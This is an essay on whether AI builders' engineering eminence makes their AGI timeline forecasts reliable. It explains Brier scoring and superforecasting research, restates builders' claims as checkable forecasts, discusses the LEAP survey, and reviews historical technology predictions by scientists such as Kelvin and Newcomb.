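# Does excellence in engineering make someone a reliable forecaster of AGI?

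## The question and how forecasts are judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Experts disagree by decades about when it will arrive. A forecast of the arrival date is called a timeline, and many of the best-known timelines come from builders, the people who design AI systems or lead the organisations that do. Builders know a great deal about AI, but how much that helps them predict dates is a separate question. The answer matters to anyone whose plans depend on when AGI arrives.

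In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, puts that at roughly 2028 or 2029 and notes that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had said three to five years. By AGI Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He is hard to dismiss because he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

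AGI forecasts also matter to people who plan alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If Hassabis is right, a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably graduate after AGI arrives, and funding should go to methods that work on models much like today's. If AGI is twenty years away, spending the same money in a hurry may only produce fixes for systems that will no longer be in use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, AGI may arrive before much of the preparation that the review recommends is complete.

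The planner can't defer to the best engineers, because they disagree. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields in one to two years. A few months earlier Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AGI "a decade away". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. The three are predicting somewhat different things, but the planner still can't plan around all three dates.

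### Three reasons to listen

An AI builder's predicted date for AGI might deserve attention because the builder is technically excellent, has information that others lack, or can help bring AGI about. All three are often true of the same person, so it is easy to misjudge which one justifies the attention.

One hypothesis is that whatever makes someone good at designing systems also makes them good at predicting what technology will do next. If so, the past predictions of eminent scientists and engineers should have been more accurate than those of less eminent people, and some of that advantage should have remained when they discussed technologies other than their own. A great engineer ten years into retirement should also still be worth asking.

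Information, by contrast, goes stale and helps only those who have access to it. An average engineer who has used an unreleased model knows something about next year that a brilliant outsider does not. Sarma and colleagues point out that the laboratories own the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. This gives insiders an advantage, though probably a short-lived one, since an unreleased model is better evidence about the next product than about 2035. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

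Some forecasters can also influence the outcome they predict. A chief executive who forecasts AGI in 2029 can hire and spend with that date in mind, so the forecast is partly a plan. Optimistic forecasts can also speed up the work by attracting money and talent. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It became a roadmap for the chip industry, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". But an executive who buys chips and hires researchers still can't guarantee that the method they are working on will be enough to produce AGI.

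The reasons to believe a forecaster are easiest to tell apart when only some of them apply to a person. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came to AI from start-ups and investing, not from research. His dates for AGI may reflect a lot of information and influence, but engineering excellence is a poor reason to believe them. An academic who invented an important method but has never worked at a large laboratory has the technical excellence but may lack the information and influence. The following sections test each reason separately.

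### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Any such test needs a way to score forecasters, and the usual one starts from probabilities. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency: of the things a calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Neither can be measured without resolution, the settling of each forecast as true or false under a rule fixed beforehand. (Some statisticians use "resolution" for a quantity close to discrimination. Here it only ever means the settling.)

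The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and six of them happen. Each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, for an average of 0.33. The table compares that average with the results of other possible forecasts for the same ten events.

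| Forecasts for the ten events | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 |
| 80% for five events, of which four happened; 40% for the other five, of which two happened | 0.20 |

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The confident forecaster did worse than that, despite being right more often than wrong. A person who always says 90% has to be right more than seven times in ten to beat a flat 50%.

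The score of 0.33 has two parts. The first, (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, is the penalty for saying 90% when the true rate was 60%. The second, 0.24, remains even if the forecaster fixes the calibration and says 60% every time. Getting below 0.24 requires discrimination, which means separating the likelier events from the less likely ones. The forecaster in the last row does this while also being perfectly calibrated, which lowers the score by another 0.04.

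One of the two faults is worse for the planner. If events to which a builder gives a 90% chance have reliably happened about 60% of the time, the planner can treat the next 90% as 60% and still get some use from it. The planner can't make that kind of correction for a builder whose confident predictions come true no more often than the doubtful ones.

### Why one hit or one miss shows little

Suppose a builder is either well calibrated or overconfident in the way just described, so that things given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time if the builder is calibrated and 60% of the time if the builder is overconfident. The planner starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the builder makes one prediction at 90% and it comes true, the planner should raise the chance of good calibration only from 50% to 90/(90 + 60), or 60%. A miss is more informative. A calibrated builder has a 10% chance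 of missing and an overconfident one has a 40% chance, so a miss lowers the chance of good calibration to 20%. If the builder makes ten separate predictions at 90% and six come true, the odds against good calibration are about 22 to 1.

Someone is also more likely to be right by luck when many people are guessing. If a hundred people each pick a year at random from the next twenty, about five will pick the right one and look prescient afterwards.

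This is why serious studies of forecasting are so large. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) assessed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made over two years, but these concerned only 199 events. The number of events matters too, because several forecasts of one event are largely right or wrong together. The same applies to a builder who keeps revising a date. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports that Hassabis saw a very good chance of AGI within five years in April, said three to five years two months later, and said two to three in October. All three statements concern a single event, so its outcome will add much less to his record than the outcomes of three unrelated predictions would.

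No AGI forecast has resolved yet, so nobody has a track record on AGI itself. People can instead check how builders and others did on nearer-term or smaller questions, then argue about how much those results carry over to AGI.

### Superforecasters, and the inside and outside view

The forecasters with the best-documented records are the superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past tournaments. The name comes from a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly geopolitical, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, under the psychologists Philip Tetlock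 and Barbara Mellers. (Its published scores use the original form of the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions is exactly twice the one above, so 0.33 would appear as 0.66.)

Part of the winning strategy was to put each year's top performers together in elite teams. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, they didn't slip back towards the average, although one would expect many of them to, since some of any year's winners were merely lucky. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock, superforecasters put probabilities of 72% to 76% on things that went on to happen, a measure of their discrimination. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found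 good calibration beyond this elite too. Confidence among the tournament's forecasters roughly matched accuracy, with about 3% overconfidence.

Researchers can measure forecasting skill, and some people have more of it than others, but it is much less clear whether that skill extends to AGI. The tournament questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. An AGI timeline covers years or decades, and people don't agree on what would settle it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as showing who is more accurate "on which topics", which leaves open whether accuracy on one topic carries over to another. Sarma and colleagues argue that AI researchers have expertise in the domain but not in forecasting, that superforecasters have expertise in forecasting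 but not in the domain, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting one against the other on AGI.

Builders also tend to start from the inside view, while superforecasters tend to start from the outside view. The inside view bases a forecast on the details of the case, such as what current models can do, how fast they are improving, and which obstacles are left. The outside view bases it on how similar cases turned out, such as how often technologies that their makers promised within three years arrived on time. A builder's private knowledge mostly helps with the inside view. The outside view doesn't require access to a laboratory, but it does require a set of similar cases, and it is fair to object that nothing in history is very similar to AGI.

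### What counts as outside the field

An outside-field prediction is a prediction about a technology in which the speaker had not done the main technical work. What matters is the work, whatever the speaker's degree or job title. Distance comes in degrees, and for someone who designs language models they look like this:

- Same discipline, another application. The designer predicts when driverless cars will be common. The learning methods are familiar, but the roads, sensors and safety rules are not.
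- Neighbouring discipline. The designer predicts progress in chip manufacturing or neuroscience. Some of the mathematics carries over, and little of the practical knowledge of what goes wrong.
- Unrelated discipline. The designer predicts when fusion power will be cheap. Beyond general intelligence and scientific training, the main thing that carries over is reputation.

The distance between a prediction and the forecaster's expertise can vary widely, even within one interview. In the October interview, Hassabis spoke about AGI, curing cancer, fundamental physics and regulation. AI is his own field, and cancer is close to it, given AlphaFold and the drug company he also runs. On physics and regulation, he speaks as an intelligent outsider.

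Predicting AGI may lie partly outside every builder's field, although it looks like the clearest case of a prediction inside one. AGI's arrival depends on economics, supply and adoption as well as on model design. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effects on the economy. Computer scientists usually forecast existence, and economists the effects. The gap between the two can be long. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. The gap may be much shorter for software, which a company can distribute almost at once, and perhaps shorter still if the systems help with their own deployment. A model designer has no special training in judging how long it will be.

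Someone forecasting only when AGI will first exist can ignore adoption, but must still consider the supply of chips and electricity. Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck in April 2026. In July, Altman named transistors and electricity, and admitted he had badly underestimated how much computing AI would need, according to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. Chip factories and power stations depend on construction times, permits and finance, and skill at designing models helps little in predicting these.

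OpenAI's planning shows how forecasts can go wrong even for people with excellent information. In *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙 reports Altman's recollection that in early 2025 the company worried its revenue would not grow fast enough to justify the computing power it was buying. It expanded into consumer apps and media partly as a hedge, to keep the chips in use. Revenue across the industry then grew faster than expected, and Altman now says the worry sounds absurd. His errors about computing and revenue were both underestimates. The parts of AGI outside a builder's field are therefore a reason to be less certain about the date, but not, on their own, a reason to expect a later one.

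## Turning a builder's statement into a forecast that can be checked

Builders rarely give their AGI dates in a form that anyone could score. Investors can be vaguer still. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, open with a remark that Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, made in January 2025: AGI was coming "very, very soon". Nothing could ever count against that, because it has no deadline and no definition. Most builders are more specific, but their remarks still need some work before anyone can calculate a Brier score from them:

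1. Find the speaker's original words and the date of the remark.
2. Identify the event, the deadline and the probability.
3. Write a resolution rule that two people who disagree about AI would apply in the same way.
4. Note what the speaker left open, including any gap that the person writing the rule had to fill.

### The original words

News reports often make a forecast look earlier or firmer than it was. When Hassabis said "two to three years" in October 2026, the French site 24matins ran the headline *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) ("Demis Hassabis forecasts the arrival of AGI as early as 2028"). The headline gives only the early end of his range and omits the "could" and the mention of 2029 that appear in the article.

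InternetUA's *AGI може з'явитися до 2030 року* (2026) quotes Hassabis in June 2026 as expecting AGI perhaps around 2030, plus or minus a year, but its headline has "by 2030". "Around 2030" leaves a good chance that AGI comes after 2030, which would make "by 2030" wrong. 澎湃新闻 gave his June forecast as three to five years with an error of at most one year. If both reports go back to the same estimate, the Chinese one counts the margin twice, since 2030 plus or minus a year is already roughly three to five years from June 2026.

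A speaker's own company can also restate a forecast with more certainty. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI, his term for roughly what others call AGI, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", a line that jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, includes in a yearly collection of AI predictions. Anthropic wrote "will" where Amodei had written "could", and left out the possibility of a much longer wait. Amodei may have grown more confident in those five months, but a scorer should still treat the two statements as separate forecasts.

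Numerical claims also require careful interpretation. ИноСМИ published a Russian version of TIME's profile of OpenAI, Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), as *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026). In its summary, OpenAI puts itself 80% of the way to AGI. That figure is a share of the distance, not a probability. It doesn't imply a date either, because the last 20% could take longer than the first 80%.

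### The event, the deadline and the probability

People may misremember which event a forecast predicted. In 2025 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, predicted that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Roose can reasonably count that as a correct forecast, but it doesn't establish whether AGI exists.

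A forecast gets the wrong deadline when someone mistakes a lower limit for a date. Bindu Reddy, who runs the AI company Abacus.AI, said in 2025 that true AGI was "at least 18 months away". jessicata's collection lists this under predictions for 2026, but her statement would be just as true if AGI came in 2040. One of jessicata's readers pointed out a different mistake. The research organisation Forethought had predicted a century's worth of progress in the ten years after transformative AI arrives, but the list counted the ten years from 2025.

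Even a builder's complete forecast can be reported as several different dates. Suppose a builder gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 14% in 2029, 11% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years and "never". The earliest year the builder takes seriously is 2027, the most likely year is 2029, and the median, the point by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2031. A journalist could accurately quote any of the three, and most readers would take it for the median. The scenario *AI 2027* is easy to misread this way because its title names 2027, while its forecasters' rough median for a key milestone, an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineers do, was 2028.

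Builders mostly state probabilities in words. "Probably" must mean more than 50%, but it could mean 60% or 90%, and if the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is more than twice as large at 90% as at 60%. A scorer who has to choose a number should score the forecast at both 60% and 90% and check whether the verdict on the speaker changes.

### The resolution rule

A rule for judging a forecast, such as "an AI scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3", has to specify which games count and whether added software is allowed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. In August 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, pointed to his company's 100% score on it. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), Nvidia had taken Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% alone, and added software that gave it a lasting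 memory and a supervisor to steer it away from dead ends. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that Nvidia had solved the public demonstration games, not the benchmark itself.

A rule also has to still work if the definition of AGI changes. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Franzen (2026) quotes that definition in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, which reports the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a model Brockman presented as possibly the first AGI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, changes "most" to "all" when paraphrasing the definition, which makes the test much harder to meet. This is another reason to look up the original.

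Brockman didn't measure Astra against the Charter. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Hermes (2026) reports in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* that days earlier Altman had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term".

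Forlini reports that Brockman once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thinks it has come in pieces. He may have a point, since a gradual arrival is hard to date. But anyone scoring an old OpenAI forecast should use the definition OpenAI used at the time. Otherwise the company can make its forecasts come true by changing the definition. If the old definition was too vague to apply, the scorer can resolve the forecast under two reasonable readings and publish both results.

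### Four builders' statements, restated

In 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said that digital superintelligence "may happen this year" and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything". His statement can be rewritten as a forecast that, with a probability close to 100%, an AI will outperform the best human at every mental task by 31 December 2026. Musk left open whether one system has to do all of this and whether physical skills count. A fair rule would require a single system, leave out physical skills, and count the forecast as false if independent testers find one mental task at which human experts reliably do better. This forecast is very useful to score because it is extreme, it has a date, and a single counterexample would disprove it.

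Altman's best-known forecast is milder. He said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends on 20 January 2029. The natural definition of AGI here is the one in OpenAI's Charter, though Altman doesn't mention it in that sentence. "Probably" has the problem described above, and "developed" adds another, since a laboratory can develop a system without releasing it. A rule might therefore allow an extra year for evidence about unreleased systems to come out. Altman has since moved his date earlier. In July 2026 he called AGI very close and put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 near the threshold, as 龙 reports, and a month later he gave the end of 2026 as his date, according to 新智元. These should count as new forecasts, because if AGI arrives in 2028, the 2026 forecast will have been wrong even though the one about the president's term was right.

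Amodei's forecast about code shows what happens when nobody decides before the deadline how a forecast will be judged. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". By the time the six months were up, people were arguing about what he had meant. jessicata judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count lines of code, because a trivial script can produce any number of them. One reader answered that lines are the natural measure and probably the one Amodei had in mind. It was also unclear whether he meant the world's code, that of large technology companies, or Anthropic's own. Another reader, going by the transcript, noted that Amodei had been talking about jobs, which suggests 90% of economically useful code. The forecast may well fail on all of these interpretations, but people who choose a measure after the deadline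 already know whether it will help or hurt the speaker.

Anthropic's "powerful AI" statement has a similar gap, and its deadline of early 2027 hasn't passed. Anthropic described systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and can work through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. One reader of the collection took this to cover only what a laureate could do in that time, not a prizewinning discovery, which takes years. A rule written now could have judges compare AI and expert work, without knowing which is which, on week-long tasks in a fixed list of disciplines. The forecast would resolve on 31 March 2027.

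The first step with Hassabis's forecasts is to convert the number of years into calendar dates. In 2025 he said three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030. The same words in June 2026 meant 2029 to 2031, and "two to three years" in October 2026 means October 2028 to October 2029. The midpoint of the October forecast is more than a year earlier than that of the June one. But the October range still falls within the range he gave in 2025, so much of the apparent shortening since then is just time passing.

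Hassabis has described a second test for AGI besides the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala calls it the Einstein Test, and it concerns original discovery. In 2025 Hassabis gave the examples of an AI that could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, or invent a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. Proving an existing conjecture would not be enough. An AI could pass that test and still be poor at ordinary office work, so a rule for judging the forecast has to choose one test or require both. Hassabis also didn't give a probability for his range of dates. AGI in 2032 would be a bad miss if he is 90% sure of the range, but unremarkable if he is 50% sure.

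### The dates builders give now

Some builders think AGI is already here, usually because they have a different idea of what "general" requires. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google interviewed in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as separate. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On that view, AGI arrived with language models, as Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies took it up, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first.

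The table gives the dates as they stood in early December 2026, with numbers of years converted to calendar dates.

| Builder and role | Date given | What counts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, vice president at Google, AI researcher | Already here | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level | Argues it outright |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, engineer | Here or arriving now (September 2026) | "Gray, fuzzy thing" | "Not unreasonable" |
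| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, engineer | Here for many tasks (August 2026) | None; 新智元 reports his view that the industry hasn't agreed what intelligence is | No figure |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, from start-ups and investing | End of 2026 (August 2026) | OpenAI's Charter, though he calls the term poorly defined | No figure |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | By the end of 2026 (2025) | Smarter than any human at anything | "For sure" |
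| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, former AI researcher | 2027 to early 2028 (January 2026) | Nobel level in several fields | "Quite likely", of a similar forecast in 2025 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, AI researcher | By 2028 (2025) | Not stated with the date | 50% |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, AI researcher | October 2028 to October 2029 (October 2026) | All human cognitive abilities | No figure |
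| Andrej Karpathy, founding member of OpenAI, AI researcher | About 2035 (October 2025) | Any economically valuable task, at human level or better | No figure |
| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner, AI researcher | Several years if not a decade, possibly much longer (2024) | Human-level AI, which he doubts language models alone can reach | No figure |
| Ben Goertzel, founder of SingularityNET, AI researcher | No date; not yet (September 2026) | Includes a creative spark, which he finds missing in Astra | No figure |
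| Rodney Brooks, co-founder of iRobot, roboticist | No AGI date; a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048 (2018) | Not stated | No figure |

Only Legg's entry has an event, a deadline and a numerical probability, and even its definition has to come from another source. The builders with the latest dates also made the oldest statements, so part of the spread may come from when people spoke. LeCun or Karpathy might give an earlier date today. Brooks gave 2048 as the earliest date, so reading it as a median would make him look more optimistic than he is.

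Eminent builders disagree about when AGI will arrive, so eminence isn't enough to decide whose forecast to trust. Brockman and Karpathy were both at OpenAI from the start. In September 2026 Brockman thought AGI had arrived, but less than a year earlier Karpathy had put it a decade away. A planner who decides to trust the most eminent builder still has to choose among several, and will probably choose the one whose date already seemed plausible.

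Some of this disagreement is only about what "AGI" means. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis work for the same company and might agree entirely on what today's models can and can't do. But Karpathy's definition is close to OpenAI's, and if anything a little stricter, so his disagreement with Altman seems to be about what will happen.

### How much the definition matters: the LEAP survey

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its questions about AGI, asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026. LEAP's unusually exact definition of AGI is a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical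 tasks in that occupation. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals get better by using AI. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The organisers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. The organisers also asked which year this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Under the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

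The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only within the 80% of cases where AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A report that leaves out this condition would wrongly give the chance as 50%.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians from a panel doesn't give exactly the median of its members' overall forecasts. The first row may matter most to someone planning alignment research, because it gives a 20% chance by 2039, which is well within a career. Someone who hears only "experts say 2050" could think there is nothing to prepare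 for until then.

The LEAP definition is much harder to meet than most definitions in the table of builders. A system that outperformed top professionals in every office job except one would not meet it, while by Agüera y Arcas's definition AGI would have arrived years earlier. The definition in OpenAI's Charter requires only "most" economically valuable work, but it doesn't exclude physical work, so a purely digital system could in principle meet LEAP's definition without meeting OpenAI's. LEAP's resolution rule may also push the date back, because a majority of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, and the arguments over Astra suggest that could take a while.

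Even the LEAP organisers describe the arrival of AGI in two ways. A footnote in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as the point when a commercial system outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Compared with the longer definition, this one requires more skill but omits the cost limit and the requirement to cover every occupation. Anyone who quotes the 2050 forecast should include the longer definition.

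The same panel's dates vary widely with the milestone. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, about twenty years before the median date for AGI. Hassabis and the panel were answering different questions, so part of the two-decade gap between his 2028 or 2029 and the panel's 2050 comes from that difference rather than from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. We can't tell from the survey how large that part is. Finding out would require asking Hassabis, Altman and Amodei for their probabilities under the LEAP definition.

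## What eminent scientists and engineers predicted outside their own fields

Nobody can score an AGI forecast yet, but the outcomes of many older predictions about other technologies are known. If talent for science or engineering carries over to forecasting, those predictions should show it. But most of the well-known ones come from collections of famous blunders, whose compilers often misquote them and nearly always leave out predictions that came true.

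### Which quotations to keep

Lord Kelvin, a founder of thermodynamics who also worked on the first Atlantic telegraph cables, often appears in collections of failed predictions. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) says he predicted that X-rays would prove to be a hoax (1883), that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible (1895), and that radio had no future (1897). But Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, as Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* recounts, so Kelvin could not have doubted them in 1883. In January 1896 he congratulated Röntgen and wrote that the paper had left him "very much astonished and delighted". The Spectator reported in 1902 that Kelvin had told a New York audience that wireless telegraphy across the oceans would soon succeed. Of the three predictions, only the one about flight resembles something he is known to have written, in a more mildly worded letter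 of 1896.

Other often-quoted predictions are also poorly sourced. The astronomer Simon Newcomb supposedly called heavier-than-air flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that people always repeat the line without a source. QuoteWise quotes the radio inventor Lee de Forest as calling television a commercial and financial impossibility, but gives no date or source. The remarks attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM, about a world market for five computers, and to the patent commissioner Charles Duell, about everything having already been invented, also lack a reliable source.

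An editor compiling a fair collection would include only predictions found in the speaker's own text or in a report from the time, and would search as hard for hits as for misses. Even then, the collection couldn't show how often eminent people are wrong. Suppose they make 1,000 predictions and 800 come true. If an editor picks the twenty funniest failures, everyone on the list is wrong, although the real failure rate is 20%. Adding a few hits would change the list's percentage, but it still wouldn't be a meaningful estimate of the real rate. Individual cases can still show how a clever person goes wrong.

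### Fifteen predictions

The table uses the same three degrees of distance from the speaker's specialty as before.

| Speaker and specialty | Distance | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Kelvin, physicist | Neighbouring | No faith in flight except by balloon (1896) | None | Powered flight in 1903 | Too pessimistic |
| Simon Newcomb, astronomer | Unrelated | A flying machine for one man needs a new metal or a new force (1901) | None | Flight with known materials in 1903 | Too pessimistic |
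| Lord Kelvin | Same discipline | Wireless telegraphy across oceans (1902) | "Shortly" | Commercial service in 1907 | None |
| Lord Kelvin | Neighbouring | Windmills will supply the world's power (1902) | None | About 8% of the world's electricity in 2024 | Unresolved |
| J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Unrelated | Usable atomic energy will come only after travel to the Moon (1924) | None | Reactor in 1942, Moon landing in 1969 | Too pessimistic |
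| Lee de Forest, radio inventor | Same discipline | No affordable home television within five years, and "very likely" not within twenty-five (about 1928) | About 1933 and 1953 | Nearly half of US homes had a set by 1953 | None at five years; too pessimistic at twenty-five |
| Vannevar Bush, electrical engineer | Neighbouring | No accurate 3,000-mile nuclear missile (1945) | "A very long period" | In service in 1959 | Too pessimistic |
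| Arthur C. Clarke, radar officer and writer | Neighbouring | Relay satellites that stay above one place on Earth (1945) | "Perhaps" fifty years | First one in 1964 | Right, but sooner than he thought |
| John von Neumann, mathematician | Same discipline | Nuclear warheads small enough for missiles (by 1954) | None | In service in 1959 | None |
| John von Neumann | Neighbouring | Energy may be free (1955) | A few decades | It isn't | Too optimistic |
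| John von Neumann | Neighbouring | Large-scale control of climate, probably (1955) | A few decades | Nobody has it | Too optimistic |
| Lee de Forest | Unrelated | Nobody will ever travel to the Moon and back (1957) | Never | 1969 | Too pessimistic |
| Lee de Forest | Same discipline | Television across oceans (1957) | Ten years | 1962 | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Same discipline | AI will do better than radiologists (2016) | Five years | Radiologists still read nearly all scans in 2021 | Too optimistic |
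| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla | Neighbouring | Over a million robotaxis on the road (2019) | End of 2020 | None | Too optimistic |

Kelvin's windmill prediction shows that how accurate a forecast looks can depend heavily on when someone checks it. Kelvin (1902), in *Startling Prediction of the World's Greatest Living Scientist*, expected windmills to supply the world's future power. The newspaper that published the article remarked that people would have ridiculed the idea had it come from anyone less famous. The prediction would have looked clearly wrong for most of the twentieth century and looks less foolish now, but it can't strictly be proven wrong because it has no deadline.

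### Kelvin and Newcomb on flight

Kelvin's genuine remark on flight comes from a letter declining to join the Aeronautical Society. The society was nearly bankrupt in late 1896, when its new secretary, Baden Baden-Powell, invited prominent scientists to become members. Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow (1860-1937)* prints Kelvin's reply of 8 December, in which he wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from the trials he had heard about. He gave no reasons and no time frame. It is fair to count this as a wrong prediction, but he had probably thought about the question for only a few minutes.

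Baden-Powell made a better forecast than Kelvin. In April 1897 he published an article predicting that aerial navigation would very probably be prominent in the next great war, and asked what Londoners would say when an enemy craft carrying dynamite hovered over St Paul's. German airships bombed London in 1915. Baden-Powell was a far less accomplished scientist than Kelvin, but he had been going up in balloons since the early 1880s.

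Newcomb thought about flight much more carefully than Kelvin. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he asked readers to imagine two flying machines of the same design, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. The larger machine has eight times the weight, because weight grows with the cube of the dimensions, but only four times the wing surface. He concluded that bigger machines are at a disadvantage, and that the first successful flying machine would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

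Suppose a small machine weighs *w* and its wings can hold up a total weight *L*. A copy *s* times larger in every dimension weighs *s*³*w*, and its wings can hold up *s*²*L*. It can therefore carry a load of *s*²*L* − *s*³*w*, which falls to zero when *s* = *L*/*w*. A machine whose wings can hold up three times its own weight could carry nothing if it were tripled in every dimension. In an October 1903 article, Newcomb repeated the argument with a machine that fits in a match case and carries a button. According to *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of that article, he concluded that anyone who wanted to travel by air with existing knowledge should look to airships, which benefit from being larger.

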